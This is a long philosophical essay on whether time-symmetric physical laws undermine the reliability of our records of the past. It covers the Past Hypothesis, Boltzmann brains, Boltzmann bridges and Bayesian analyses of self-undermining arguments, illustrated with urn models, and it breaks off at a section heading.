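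Stradis thinks a different asymmetry explains records. Footprints and beach towels tend to appear together because an earlier event, someone's visit, makes both more likely. Once we know whether anyone visited, the towel is no further evidence about the footprints. We often find such patterns when the linking event is earlier, but we never seem to find one when it is later. Reichenbach also noticed this difference, which philosophers call the fork asymmetry. Even the grains of sand in a single footprint fit the pattern, since one foot displaced them all. On this view, we learn to read records by learning which things tend to occur together, and we don't need to know anything about ready states. I can trust a photograph of a giraffe on a friend's phone without knowing how the phone's sensor has to be set up.

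According to Stradis, the fork asymmetry exists because the universe didn't begin with elaborate hidden correlations that would later produce footprints and towels together without a visitor. This condition is different from low initial entropy, but Stradis still needs both, because without low entropy the footprints and towels would most probably be random fluctuations. The two sides therefore disagree about what explains records, but both accept that our records would be worthless if entropy had not been lower in the past.

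Others reject more of Albert's account. Parker (2006), in *Thermodynamics, Reversibility and Jaynes' Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, denies that the Past Hypothesis is necessary and sufficient even for the thermodynamic asymmetry, and argues that this undermines its use in explaining records. Adlam (2023) explores an interpretation of quantum mechanics that might explain both the thermodynamic asymmetry and the asymmetry of records without a special initial state. If it does, records and the second law would still be connected, but because both have the same source.

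### Where the circle closes

Rovelli and Wolpert put the circle in a single sentence. Records are our grounds for believing the second law, and on their account records are "reliable thanks to dissipation", which is the second law at work. Grounds are reasons for a belief, while dissipation is a physical cause, so the sentence combines two claims:

- *Physical.* The marks in an old notebook match a past experiment only if entropy rose, as the second law says, in the notebook and its surroundings.
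- *Evidential.* Our reasons for believing the second law come largely from notebooks like this one.

These don't yet make a circle of reasons. A student can learn the theory of electricity from a book by the light of an electric lamp. The lamp works only if something like the theory is true, but the student doesn't need to know the theory before reading. To get a circle, we have to add that nobody is justified in trusting a notebook unless they are already justified in believing the second law. This added claim is a version of "reliability first", and the physics doesn't support or refute it.

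Still, the physical claim affects anyone who learns of it. Let L be the claim that the second law held over the relevant period, and R the claim that the records are reliable. Then:

P(R) = P(R | L) × P(L) + P(R | not-L) × P(not-L)

Since P(R | L) can't exceed 1, P(R) can't exceed P(L) + P(R | not-L) × P(not-L). Suppose a reader is 90% confident of the law and thinks the records would have a 1% chance of being reliable without it. The reader's confidence in the records can then be at most 90.1%. If open systems could often keep good records even while the universe's entropy was falling, that chance might be as high as 50%, and the limit would rise to 95%.

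Records of the past can be trusted only as far as the claim that entropy was lower then, whether the reader came to trust the second law or the records first. A reason to doubt that entropy was lower yesterday is therefore also a reason to doubt the records of yesterday. The time-symmetry of the laws of mechanics appears to provide such a reason.

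## Do time-symmetric laws imply that our records are false?

A glass of water contains a half-melted ice cube. If nobody touches the glass, the cube will almost certainly be smaller in ten minutes, because there are far more ways to arrange the molecules as a smaller cube in colder water than as a bigger cube in warmer water. Most of us would add that the cube was bigger ten minutes ago. But if we count arrangements for the past as we did for the future, we conclude that the cube was smaller then and has been growing since.

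Every exact arrangement of molecules that looks like the glass does now has a twin in which the molecules are in the same places but moving in the opposite directions. The twin looks the same, and because the laws of mechanics are time-symmetric, its future is the original's past run backwards. So if 99.9999% of the arrangements lead to a smaller cube in ten minutes, then 99.9999% of them came from a smaller cube ten minutes ago. Someone who knows only how the glass looks now, and who treats all the arrangements as equally probable, has to be as confident that the cube was smaller ten minutes ago as that it will be smaller in ten minutes.

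This reasoning grew out of an objection that Josef Loschmidt raised in the 1870s to Boltzmann's statistical account of entropy. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) describes this objection, now known as the reversibility objection, and the usual response to it, the Past Hypothesis. The objection matters for records because books, fossils and brains are part of the present state of the world. Lazarovici and Reichert (2018), in *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis*, point out that without a low-entropy past, our present records are much more likely to have come from a chance fluctuation than from the events they seem to record. Sinan Dogramaci, in *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, gives examples of beliefs that would then be false, such as that there was an ice age, that museum fossils came from living dinosaurs, and that Africa and South America were once joined.

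### A hundred balls in two urns

We can do the calculation exactly for a toy system of 100 balls in two urns. At each step, someone picks a ball at random and tosses a coin to decide whether to move it to the other urn. As with the gas in a box, an even split has the highest entropy, and in the long run the split is usually close to even.

Suppose the left urn has 80 balls now. The next ball picked has a 0.8 chance of being in the left urn and a 0.5 chance of moving, so the left urn loses a ball with probability 0.4. It gains one with probability 0.1. On average, the excess over 50 shrinks by 1% per step. After ten steps the expected excess is 30 × 0.99¹⁰, or 27.1, so the left urn holds 77.1 balls on average.

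We can use Bayes' theorem to infer how many balls the left urn had one step ago. If it had 81, the chance of losing one was 81/200, or 0.405. If it had 79, the chance of gaining one was 21/200, or 0.105. The likelihood ratio therefore favours 81 by nearly 4 to 1. But over a long run, the urn has 79 balls about 15 times as often as it has 81, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of 79. The odds that it will have 79 rather than 81 one step from now are also 4 to 1. The backward and forward probabilities match for any number of steps, so the expected number ten steps ago was also 77.1.

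If all we know is that the urn has 80 balls now, there is a 16% chance that it had 79 a step ago and will have 79 again a step from now, and only a 4% chance that it is on its way down from 81 to 79. Our best guess is therefore that the number of balls is near a peak.

### Adding a record

Suppose a card next to the urns reads "51 steps ago, all 100 balls were on the left". If that is true, the expected number on the left now is 79.9, and the chance of exactly 80 is about 12%. If the balls were just in their usual mix 51 steps ago, the chance of finding 80 now is about 4 in 10 billion. The likelihood ratio therefore favours the card's claim by about 280 million to one. But left to themselves, the balls are all on the left only about once in 10³⁰ steps, so the posterior odds on the claim are still only about 2 in 10²².

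I have used the number of balls as evidence here, but not the card. In a real laboratory the card would be excellent evidence, because people put balls into urns much more often than balls gather there by chance. But when the system is the whole universe, nobody is outside it to set it up. The card, the ink and the writer's brain are part of the present state we are trying to explain. A history in which somebody watched the balls and wrote the card requires a living writer, who needs food, which depends on a hot Sun, and so requires an earlier state of much lower entropy. If we judge by counting arrangements, the card is far more likely to have formed by accident.

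How much of the world would have to form by chance depends on what we take as given about the present. If I take only my own thoughts and apparent memories as given, the least improbable fluctuation is a lone brain that has them, called a Boltzmann brain. If I also take the room and the street as given, the least improbable fluctuation is a patch of ordinary-looking world surrounded by equilibrium, which Dogramaci calls a "Boltzmann Bubble", a name he borrows from Eddy Keming Chen. Dogramaci grants that we know about our surroundings, and even that we didn't pop into existence seconds ago, but argues that the threat to our beliefs about dinosaurs and the Big Bang remains.

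### Could the laws be less symmetric than they look?

The laws of physics are not perfectly time-symmetric, because some processes involving a particle called the neutral K meson violate the symmetry. Price, in *The Thermodynamic Arrow*, explains why this asymmetry doesn't explain the second law. If it did, entropy would decrease in a galaxy made of antimatter, because antimatter violates the symmetry in the opposite direction. But physicists expect antimatter stars to shine just like ours. Photons would also have to behave in both ways at once, because they are their own antiparticles.

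Time-symmetric molecular collisions also can't explain by themselves why entropy rises. Price points out that a time-symmetric mechanism that kept entropy from falling would do so in both directions of time, so entropy would have to stay constant. Boltzmann's original proof avoided this by assuming "molecular chaos", roughly that molecules are uncorrelated *before* they collide, which already treats the two directions differently. Price prefers Boltzmann's later account, in which an asymmetry appears only when we fix a low entropy at one end.

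That account leaves us to decide at which time, or times, to fix the entropy.

### The entropy conjecture

Wolpert and colleagues think that most of the confusion in this area comes from leaving that decision implicit. They begin with three claims about entropy, which they say physicists widely accept outside cosmology and which they call the entropy conjecture:

- The probabilities for how entropy changes are the same at every time.
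- If we know the entropy at one time only, the probabilities for any interval later are the same as for that interval earlier.
- If the one known value is well below the maximum, expected entropy is higher at later times. (By the second claim, it is also higher at earlier times.)

Any process that satisfies the first two claims is a *Boltzmann process*. Writing xₜ for the entropy at time t, they require, for every interval k:

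P(xₜ₊ₖ = a | xₜ = b) = P(xₜ₋ₖ = a | xₜ = b)

P(xₜ₊ₖ = a | xₜ = b) = P(xₜ = a | xₜ₋ₖ = b)

The first line expresses symmetry in time, and the second that the date makes no difference. The process must also be Markov, meaning that, given the present value, earlier values provide no further information about the future. The urns meet all three conditions.

If we fix no values, a Boltzmann process has the same probabilities at every time. The expected number of balls in the left urn is 50 at every step, past or future. So we have to add any assumption that entropy was low at some time. Wolpert and colleagues call this "nailing" the process to a value at a time. The process doesn't determine which times to nail, just as the rules for moving balls don't determine when somebody last looked in the urn. On their reading, Boltzmann showed that entropy follows a process of this kind, but not that we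 should nail it to the present or to the Big Bang.

### Where to put the nail

They define the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the Past Hypothesis in almost the same words. Both hypotheses assume the entropy conjecture, fix the value of the process at a single time, and set that value far below the long-run average. The Boltzmann brain hypothesis fixes the present entropy, while the Past Hypothesis fixes the entropy at or shortly after the Big Bang.

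They also consider an intermediate hypothesis, on which entropy was lowest in the year 1000. Entropy has risen ever since, so the second law has held for a thousand years and every physics experiment happened as recorded. Before 1000, entropy was higher. The Domesday Book of 1086 would record a real survey, but the ruins of Rome would have formed by chance, as would the thousands of tree rings dated to before 1000 that researchers use to calibrate radiocarbon dates. This hypothesis lets scientists keep all their evidence for the laws of mechanics, so it avoids the charge of undermining itself that critics make against the Boltzmann brain hypothesis.

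We can compare these choices using the urns. Let the Big Bang be 51 steps ago, with 100 balls on the left, and the year 1000 be 20 steps ago, with 87 on the left. Now there are 80. The table gives the expected number on the left, so numbers closer to 50 mean higher entropy. For the last row, I let every ball switch independently with a probability of 1/200 per step, which makes the calculation easier and doesn't change the other rows.

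| Values fixed | 51 steps ago | 20 steps ago | 10 steps ago | Now | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present only (Boltzmann brain) | 68.0 | 74.5 | 77.1 | 80 | 77.1 |
| Year 1000 only | 77.1 | 87 | 83.5 | 80.3 | 77.4 |
| Big Bang only (Past Hypothesis) | 100 | 86.6 | 83.1 | 79.9 | 77.1 |
| Big Bang and present | 100 | 86.6 | 83.2 | 80 | 77.1 |

The four rows give almost identical predictions about the future, so waiting to see whether entropy keeps rising won't help us choose between them. They differ only about the past, which we know through records.

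Wolpert and colleagues conclude that the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the Past Hypothesis have the same form, since we can turn one into the other by moving the time at which we fix the entropy from today back to the Big Bang. This is correct, but it doesn't make the two hypotheses equally believable. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) gives the usual reason for treating the Big Bang as special. If we fix the entropy at the start of an experiment, the counting argument implies that it was higher just before, and the same problem arises at any earlier time we choose, except a first moment, which has nothing before it.

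The urn model can't represent this difference because a Boltzmann process has no first step. If we fix 100 balls 51 steps ago, the expected number 61 steps ago is 95.2, so the supposed beginning is the bottom of an earlier fluctuation. Wolpert and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the state at an earlier time leads them to the "fluctuation" version of the Past Hypothesis. The view that the universe simply began in a low-entropy state is different, and the entropy conjecture, which treats all times alike, doesn't cover it.

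### Fixing two values

Most physicists believe that they know something about entropy both near the Big Bang and now. For a Boltzmann process fixed at an early time 0 and a final time f, the probabilities at a time t in between are:

P(xₜ = c | x₀ = a, x_f = b) = P(xₜ = c | x₀ = a) × P(x_f = b | xₜ = c) / P(x_f = b | x₀ = a)

The numerator is the chance of going from the start to c times the chance of going from c to the end. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

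Knowing the count at a second time can greatly change what we infer about the past. If the left urn has 80 balls now and we know nothing else, it had 79 a step ago with probability 0.4 and 81 with probability 0.1. Suppose we learn that it also had 80 two steps ago. Starting from 80, the probability of returning to 80 in two steps is 0.4 × 0.105 = 0.042 through 79, 0.1 × 0.405 = 0.0405 through 81, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 through 80. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.13 for 79, 0.12 for 81 and 0.75 for 80. The count a step ago is now only slightly more likely to have been 79 than 81, rather than four times as likely.

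*Boltzmann Bridges* (Scharnhorst, Wolpert and Rovelli 2024) uses the formula to study how expected entropy changes between two fixed values. The title refers to the Brownian bridge, a random path with both ends fixed. In one model, 50 gas particles start on the same side of a box, and each has a 1% chance of switching sides at every step. After 100 steps, we would expect about 22 to be on the other side. If we fix the final number at 25, expected entropy rises throughout. If we fix it at 10, expected entropy climbs above its final value and then falls until the last step.

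Their other model, a random walker on a lattice whose entropy depends on how far out it is, behaves more strangely. Its expected entropy can cross the curve we would get by fixing only the start, and can bend one way and then the other.

In the last row of my table, fixing both ends made almost no difference, because 80 balls is about what we would expect 51 steps after starting with 100. Suppose instead that the Big Bang was 300 steps ago and the left urn still has 80 balls. Given only the starting state, we would expect about 52. With both ends fixed, the expected number falls from 100 to about 66, then climbs back to 80. Ten steps ago it was 77.6. The second law would have held for about the first 180 steps and failed from then until now, and it would be about to hold again.

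Wolpert and colleagues think something like this could be true of our universe. They call it a highly attenuated variant of the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, because the second law would have failed only in the recent past and our sensory inputs need not have been carefully arranged to deceive us. But footprints, notebooks and photographs from that period depend on the second law too, so I don't find this variant much more comfortable.

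Such a bridge requires a very improbable present, however. If all the balls were on the left 300 steps ago, the chance of finding 80 or more there now is about 1 in 100 million. With 10,000 balls, the chance of finding 8,000 or more on the left is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰. In the 100-ball case, someone who found 80 would also have a strong reason to think they had the date wrong, since 80 is more than ten million times as likely 51 steps after the start as it is after 300. Scharnhorst and colleagues accept the general point, writing that the second law will almost surely hold for a system with a very large number of particles, and that the correction matters mainly for small systems.

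How precisely we know the present entropy also matters. Kazemian, Farhani and Javanmard (2026), in *Closed Quantum Boltzmann Bridges*, replaced the exact final value in the gas model with a noisy measurement, and found that as the noise increased, the bridge moved back towards the curve conditioned on the start alone. In the simplest quantum version they studied, entropy keeps oscillating instead of settling down, but the classical bridge reappears when each particle has enough hidden internal states.

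### Does the Past Hypothesis leave out the present?

Wolpert and colleagues propose that the nails include every pair of a time and an entropy value that we are highly confident of, and no others. This is the usual Bayesian requirement to use all the evidence. One argument for it is that people who violate it can be led to accept sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

The Boltzmann brain hypothesis breaks the rule by leaving out what cosmologists have learned about the Big Bang. Wolpert and colleagues say that the Past Hypothesis breaks it too, by leaving out the entropy of the universe today. They consider this the worse violation, because we know today's entropy more directly than the early universe's entropy, which cosmologists infer through a very long chain of reasoning. They conclude that any physicist willing to accept the Past Hypothesis should, absent other arguments, accept the Boltzmann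 brain hypothesis instead. They add that before Hubble, when nobody had evidence of a Big Bang, scientists who knew the rest of today's theory should arguably have concluded that they were Boltzmann brains.

Some versions of the Past Hypothesis fit this description. *Taming Entanglement* quotes Mathias Frisch, who writes that we can block the reversibility objection if we conditionalize "not on the present macro-state but on a low-entropy initial state". Price's example of a gas confined at the start also fixes only one end. Scharnhorst and colleagues call the appeal to a low-entropy past "wrong as stated", by which they mean that low entropy at one past time is not enough to give us the second law now. They are right about that, since the bridges are counterexamples.

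But this isn't how everyone uses the Past Hypothesis. Dogramaci says the standard response, which he takes from Albert, is to conditionalize on the Past Hypothesis "as well as on our observations". The *Field Guide* likewise describes Albert as using the current state together with the Past Hypothesis, and Lazarovici and Reichert add the initial state to the observed present one. These approaches all include the present, so they belong in the last row of the table, which is what the rule of Wolpert and colleagues recommends.

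Using both values doesn't by itself guarantee that entropy has been rising, as the 300-step example shows. But Albert's Past Hypothesis, as Dogramaci states it, says that the universe began in the *kind* of low-entropy state that was likely to lead to the entropy we now observe. If so, the present entropy is close to what we would expect, and the last two rows of the table agree. I therefore think the charge of omitting data fails against Albert. A critic can still ask what justifies believing that the universe began in such a state, but that is a different objection.

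Albert's version also uses more than two entropy values. Two notebooks can have the same entropy but contain different entries, so we can't tell from a process that tracks only entropy whether a particular notebook is accurate. According to Dogramaci, the Past Hypothesis is also meant to predict orderly connections between things. For example, a shoebox with a left shoe usually has a right shoe too, and portraits look like the people who sat for them. The match between a true record and what it records is one of these connections. The formal comparison leaves them out, which makes it clearer but less informative about records.

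### Is the entropy of the Big Bang evidence?

The rule is to fix every value we are highly confident of, but it doesn't specify when we are entitled to that confidence. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) rejects starting from two snapshots of the universe, one at the Big Bang and one today, because we can't observe either directly.

The same work gives the example of someone who knows only the contents of one gigabyte of memory and treats every state of the rest of the universe as equally likely. They can measure things and store the results, but their beliefs about the universe can never be more than a gigabyte away from the belief that it is in complete equilibrium. They learn only about the few things they measure.

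The objection to the two snapshots seems strongest for the Big Bang. Astronomers' present evidence consists of images, data files and published papers. If a cosmologist treats "entropy was low at the Big Bang" as part of the evidence, they are trusting those records, much as Roxanne trusted the gauge when she wrote down "the tank is full". The calculation then can't be a reason to trust the records, since it starts from the assumption that they are reliable. Wolpert and colleagues acknowledge this, and they list among the unresolved problems how anyone could justify fixing the entropy at any moment other than the present.

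However, fixing only the present isn't neutral either. Bayes' theorem gave 4 to 1 odds that the left urn had 79 balls a step ago because I assumed the balls had been mixing undisturbed for a very long time. If I had thought that somebody had probably filled the left urn that morning, the same 80 balls would have led me to the opposite conclusion. For the glass of water, the corresponding assumption was that every arrangement of molecules compatible with its present appearance is equally probable. That assumption doesn't follow from the laws of mechanics, which only determine which histories are possible. A present state that came from a bigger ice cube is as lawful as one that came from a smaller cube.

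The assumption works extremely well for predictions, and it is hard to think of a simpler one. But the evidence that it works comes from predictions. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) discusses the philosopher Wayne Myrvold's view that we shouldn't expect it to work in both directions in time, because we have memories of the past and no comparable knowledge of the future. On this view, we don't need a Past Hypothesis to cancel the conclusion that the ice cube used to be smaller, because we had no good reason to draw that conclusion.

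I think this is right about the ice cube, since I remember taking it out of the freezer. It is harder to apply to all our memories at once. A doubter will say that memories are part of the present state, and that we have to explain them by counting arrangements, like everything else. But to insist on this, the doubter needs to be confident of the laws of mechanics and the statistical assumption, and people learned to trust both from records.

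## Does the argument that our records are false defeat itself?

A doubter who uses mechanics to discredit every notebook has to explain how anyone learned mechanics. Rovelli and Wolpert build their reply to the Boltzmann brain hypothesis on this point. Let D be all our present data, including the marks in notebooks and our apparent memories. Let L be the time-symmetric laws of mechanics, R the claim that our records of the past are reliable, and B the hypothesis that we are a fluctuation and our apparent past never happened. The reply then goes like this:

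1. Given L and D, and equal weight for every history that fits them, B is very probable.
2. Nobody can infer L without facts about the past, which come from records, so anyone who infers L is assuming R.
3. If we assume R, we can infer L, but B is then very improbable, because B implies that R is false.
4. If we don't assume R, we have no grounds for L, and the argument for B can't start.

They compare the doubter to a prosecutor who has seen only the first of two videos. It shows Bob, who is angry with John, in John's house at the time of the shooting. Bob's fingerprints are also on the gun. The second video shows a robber taking the gun from Bob's coat and shooting John. Bob looks guilty only to someone with incomplete evidence, and L and D without R are incomplete in the same way.

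The comparison is too generous to R. A jury can watch the second video, whereas R is an assumption about how to interpret the data we already have. The calculation behind the third step also achieves less than it seems to:

P(B | D, R) = P(B | D, R, L) × P(L | D, R) + P(B | D, R, not-L) × P(not-L | D, R)

If P(B | D, R, L) is 0.001 and P(L | D, R) is 0.99, then P(B | D, R) is at most about 0.011. But B would be improbable given R whatever the laws were, since B is the claim that our records are worthless and R is the claim that they are good. We learn only that people who assume their records are reliable shouldn't conclude that they aren't. The stronger point is that without R the doubter has no reason to believe L.

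Someone might object that the laws hold whether or not anyone has grounds to believe them, so we can just ask what they imply. Rovelli and Wolpert answer that probabilities depend on what a person knows or assumes, and that we consider the laws reliable only because we consider the records reliable.

The doubter can also say that they never had to believe R. A mathematician can suppose that there is a largest prime number, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. Similarly, the doubter could suppose that the notebooks are reliable, infer the laws from them, calculate that the notebooks almost certainly came from a fluctuation, and conclude that they were never reliable. Wolpert and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if A leads to B and B contradicts A, we have to give up A, which here would apparently mean that Newton's laws are wrong.

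### Three credences that can't go together

In an appendix, Wolpert and colleagues analyze a small model of this loop. Let *a* be the claim that our records of past experiments are reliable, and *b* the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. The doubter thinks that P(b | a) is close to 1 and P(a | b) is close to 0. Most of us also think that P(a) is close to 1. The equation for two claims that support each other applies here too:

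P(a) / P(b) = P(a | b) / P(b | a)

Suppose that P(b | a) is 0.99 and P(a | b) is 0.01. Then P(b) is 99 times P(a). Someone who was also 95% sure of *a* would need a credence of about 94 in *b*, and credences can't exceed 1. At least one of the three assumptions must therefore be wrong, but the algebra doesn't show which.

Wolpert and colleagues add that the doubter's two assumptions alone don't imply that *a* is probably false. I think this is a mistake. Since P(b) is at most 1, their own equation implies that P(a) is at most 0.01/0.99, or about 1%. Anyone who trusts the records must therefore reject at least one of the two conditional probabilities.

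They suggest questioning whether P(a | b) is close to 0, because a notebook is an open system and might stay accurate even while the universe's entropy falls. But the assumption that P(b | a) is close to 1 looks more doubtful to me. P(b | a) is the probability that our past is an illusion, supposing that the notebooks correctly report last spring's experiments. If they do, there was a laboratory last spring with living people in it, so the probability should be close to 0. The doubter gets a figure close to 1 by using the notebooks to learn the laws and then calculating from the laws and the present entropy alone. The complaint about incomplete evidence is right here, because the doubter has to keep supposing that the notebooks are correct throughout the calculation, just as a mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime has to keep supposing it until the contradiction appears.

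It also follows that Rovelli and Wolpert concede too much when they accept that L and D make B very probable. If L and D did, and D and R also made L very probable, the same algebra would limit our credence in R to about 1%. To keep trusting records, they need to reject the equal weighting of histories, because calling the evidence incomplete isn't enough.

### Theories that undermine their own evidence

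Cosmologists face a version of the problem even if we grant that the Big Bang had low entropy. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, the physicist Sean Carroll compares two universes that begin alike. One lasts only about as long as ours has so far, while the other lasts about e^(10¹²²) seconds. In a region the size of our observable universe, both produce the same number of ordinary observers, between 10¹¹ and 10¹²⁴. Brains form by chance at a rate of only about e^(−10⁶⁶), but the second universe lasts long enough for these brains to vastly outnumber ordinary observers. The standard model of cosmology arguably describes a universe like the second, although Carroll thinks it may not produce such brains.

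Looking around doesn't settle which kind of observer you are. Suppose an astronomer detects the radiation left over from the Big Bang, worries that it is a fluctuation, and checks again a second later. A fluctuation should have vanished, but the radiation is still there. In the long-lived universe, though, almost all the observers who remember checking twice are fluctuations too.

Carroll calls theories of this kind cognitively unstable, meaning that they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". If such a theory is true, my belief in the physics that led me to it probably arose by chance. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, compares this to believing that it is 8:17 because a clock reads 8:17, after learning that the clock displays random times.

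Carroll proposes assigning a prior of zero, or very nearly zero, to any theory in which such observers dominate. His reason is partly practical, since he says that living with the alternative is "no way to go through life". He applies this prior to the whole theory, not only to the hypothesis that I am one of the brains, because I can't tell from the inside whether my memories are accurate.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, credit the philosophers Matthew Kotzen and Ron Avni with compelling criticisms of the appeal to instability. One difficulty is that a claim can be quite probable even if nobody can justifiably believe it. For example, nobody in a dreamless sleep can justifiably believe that they are in one, yet people spend much of their lives asleep. How long the universe lasts also doesn't depend on whether anybody in it could justifiably hold an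 opinion about its duration.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield raise a further problem. If I suppose that I am an ordinary observer with accurate records, I can stably believe that the universe will one day be full of Boltzmann brains. But a theory with a prior of zero stays at zero on that supposition too, so instability can't be the whole explanation for rejecting it.

### Primary and proximal evidence

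We could more easily accept a low credence in these theories if it followed from something we already believed. In *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, Wallace (2022) derives this low credence by distinguishing primary from proximal evidence. Primary evidence directly supports a theory, as measurements of distant exploding stars might. Proximal evidence is what we have now, mostly records and testimony about such measurements.

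Let T be the theory, E the proximal evidence, and R the claim that E is reliable about the primary evidence. As Dogramaci and Schoenfield explain, the proof needs two assumptions:

- P(R | E) is high, so we think our articles and data files are probably accurate.
- P(R | E, T) is low, so if the theory is true, they probably aren't.

The probability that T is true *and* the records are wrong can't be greater than the probability that the records are wrong:

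P(not-R | E, T) × P(T | E) ≤ P(not-R | E)

Therefore:

P(T | E) ≤ P(not-R | E) / P(not-R | E, T)

Suppose we are 95% confident in the records, but would be only 1% confident in them if T were true. Our credence in T can then be at most 0.05/0.99, or about 5%, however strongly the articles seem to support it. Trusting the records already rules out much confidence in T, so we don't need to ban T in advance.

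This is closely related to the theorem about *a* and *b*, but Wallace keeps the trust in records and rejects the theory. That is reasonable for a speculative theory about the far future. But if ordinary mechanics implied that notebooks were worthless, the same inequality would make ordinary mechanics improbable. We would then have to give up either the laws or the notebooks that support them, so it matters a great deal whether mechanics implies this without the equal weighting of past histories.

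Dogramaci and Schoenfield point out two limits to the proof. A sceptic who thinks that E gives us a reason to distrust our records will deny that P(R | E) is high. The division between primary and proximal evidence also fails to fit some cases, such as a person who looks up and seems to see a universe full of Boltzmann brains. Only the first limit matters much for notebooks, since a notebook is always proximal evidence.

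### A pill that scrambles labels

It can be reasonable to use a source's outputs to discredit the source, although the charge of self-defeat has so far assumed otherwise. Elga shows this with an invented drug. Suppose you swallow a pill from a bottle that you are fairly sure contains only aspirin. You then read the label, which describes a drug called Labelscramble that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles.

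If you conclude that you have taken Labelscramble, you seem to lose your only reason for thinking so, which was the label. If you conclude that you haven't, you have no reason to doubt your eyes, so you should believe the label. Elga avoids this loop by asking how probable your experience would be under each hypothesis. The answer depends on what you believed beforehand, and Elga gives three versions of the case.

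In one version, you were certain that the bottle was correctly labelled, that Labelscramble was the only hallucinogen around, and that your eyes were otherwise perfect. You should then be certain that you have taken the drug, because you couldn't have seen those words otherwise. This reasoning doesn't rely on what the words say being true.

In another version, you had given a small credence to many strange possibilities, such as failing eyesight, a mislabelled bottle, or some other drug. Suppose there were fifty of them, including Labelscramble, each with a prior of 0.1% and a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing this experience. If nothing strange was going on, the chance was 1 in a billion. You should now be more than 99.9% sure that something strange is going on, but only about 2% sure that it is Labelscramble.

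Elga's remaining version adds that mislabelled bottles always carry the label of a real drug, while Labelscramble makes people see a random string of 100 characters. About 10¹⁴³ such strings can be made from 26 letters and a space, and almost all are gibberish. A readable label is therefore overwhelming evidence that you haven't taken Labelscramble, although it still suggests that something is wrong.

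You don't have to trust the label in any of these versions. As with bracketing, you treat what you seemed to read as an event that needs explaining. Marks in a notebook could therefore be evidence that notebooks are unreliable, without contradiction, so long as those marks were more probable if notebooks were unreliable. But part of Rovelli and Wolpert's objection still holds, because the doubter needs a source for those probabilities and can't use physics that people learned from the notebooks.

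### Which observer are you?

In the cosmological case, the doubter also has to get from "many Boltzmann brains have exactly my evidence" to "I am probably one of them". This step relies on Center Indifference, the principle that if a possible world contains several observers who fit your evidence, you should be equally confident of being each of them, given that you are in that world. For example, if you learned that a laboratory had made 999 duplicates of you, all having your present experience, you should be only 0.1% confident that you are the original.

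Elga argues that there is no instability whether or not we accept the principle. If we reject it, we can believe both that the universe is large enough to contain many Boltzmann brains and that we are ordinary humans. If we accept it, we have to give up that combination, and the main alternatives are that we are humans in a small universe or Boltzmann brains in a large one.

The coherence of our experience then favours the small universe. A Boltzmann brain could have any experience, and most possible experiences are a jumble. Suppose that there are 10¹⁰⁰ equally probable experiences for a human and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a Boltzmann brain, and that humans in a small universe have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of finding misleading evidence that it is large. My experience is still 10⁸⁵⁰ times as probable if I am a human in a small universe as it is if I am a Boltzmann brain. The physicist Don Page also uses ordinary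 Bayesian reasoning in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017). He agrees with Carroll that the theories are unstable but denies that we need this to reject them.

The evidence for a large universe might be strong enough to reverse this result. In that case, Elga suggests, we should also take seriously the possibility that we are insane, or that everyone we have met is an actor in a conspiracy. We would probably be sure that something was wrong without being sure what. Even if the Boltzmann brain hypothesis turned out to be the most probable, we would believe it because of how probable it made our evidence, and that reason doesn't depend on trusting our memories.

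However, the argument from coherence requires us to reason as if we could have been one of the brains with jumbled experiences. Carroll describes an objection by James Hartle and Mark Srednicki to this kind of reasoning. Suppose biochemists calculate a 50% chance of life on Jupiter and predict that, if there is life, it includes a trillion intelligent Jovians. If I think of myself as a random intelligent observer in the solar system, being human makes me more than 99% sure that the Jovians don't exist, even though nobody has looked for them. Carroll therefore prefers to compare only observers who have exactly the same data. But then all of those observers have coherent experiences, so coherence is no longer evidence against being a Boltzmann brain.

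Dogramaci and Schoenfield defend the use of coherence as evidence without relying on equal credence. They start from a high prior that I am an ordinary observer. If the prior odds that I am a Boltzmann brain are 1 to 100, my evidence would make the odds even only if it were 100 times as probable for a Boltzmann brain as for an ordinary observer. But it is less probable for a Boltzmann brain, whose experiences are random, so it lowers the odds. This is true even if the same evidence makes it almost certain that the universe will contain countless Boltzmann brains.

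For this to work, the evidence must be that *I* have this experience, not just that somebody does, which would be nearly certain in a large enough universe. They support this with the example of an urn that contains three marbles, at least one red and at least one blue. You know that other people have drawn from it and that some of them got red. If you then draw a red marble yourself, your credence that two of the three are red should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. You already knew that somebody had drawn red, so your new evidence must be about your own draw.

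They also argue directly against equal credence. Suppose a cosmologist finds two theories equally well supported. According to one, 99% of the brains with her evidence are Boltzmann brains, and according to the other, none are. Under the principle, if she supposes that she is an ordinary observer, the odds on the first theory drop from even to 1 to 100. I don't find this result absurd by itself, since a patient who learns that she got the real drug also has evidence against the theory that 99% of patients got a placebo. But Dogramaci and Schoenfield add a plausible assumption, that a Boltzmann brain's random experiences are no evidence about cosmology and leave the first theory less than 50% probable. They then prove something I find much harder to accept, that no evidence could raise the cosmologist's credence in that theory to 50%, even if she supposes that she is an ordinary observer whose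 instruments work.

Others think that counting observers is the wrong approach. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, a person with no inductive bias would have to conclude they were probably a Boltzmann brain even in a universe that contained none, but with a suitable universal prior, people would make ordinary inferences even if they knew the universe was full of Boltzmann brains. *Realism about the external world* (2026) discusses the view that it is a category mistake to ask which of the matching pieces of matter is really you. We can still ask what you will experience next, for example whether life on Earth will continue as usual or everything will suddenly disintegrate, but the answer to that also depends on the prior.

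### When the evidence itself looks suspicious

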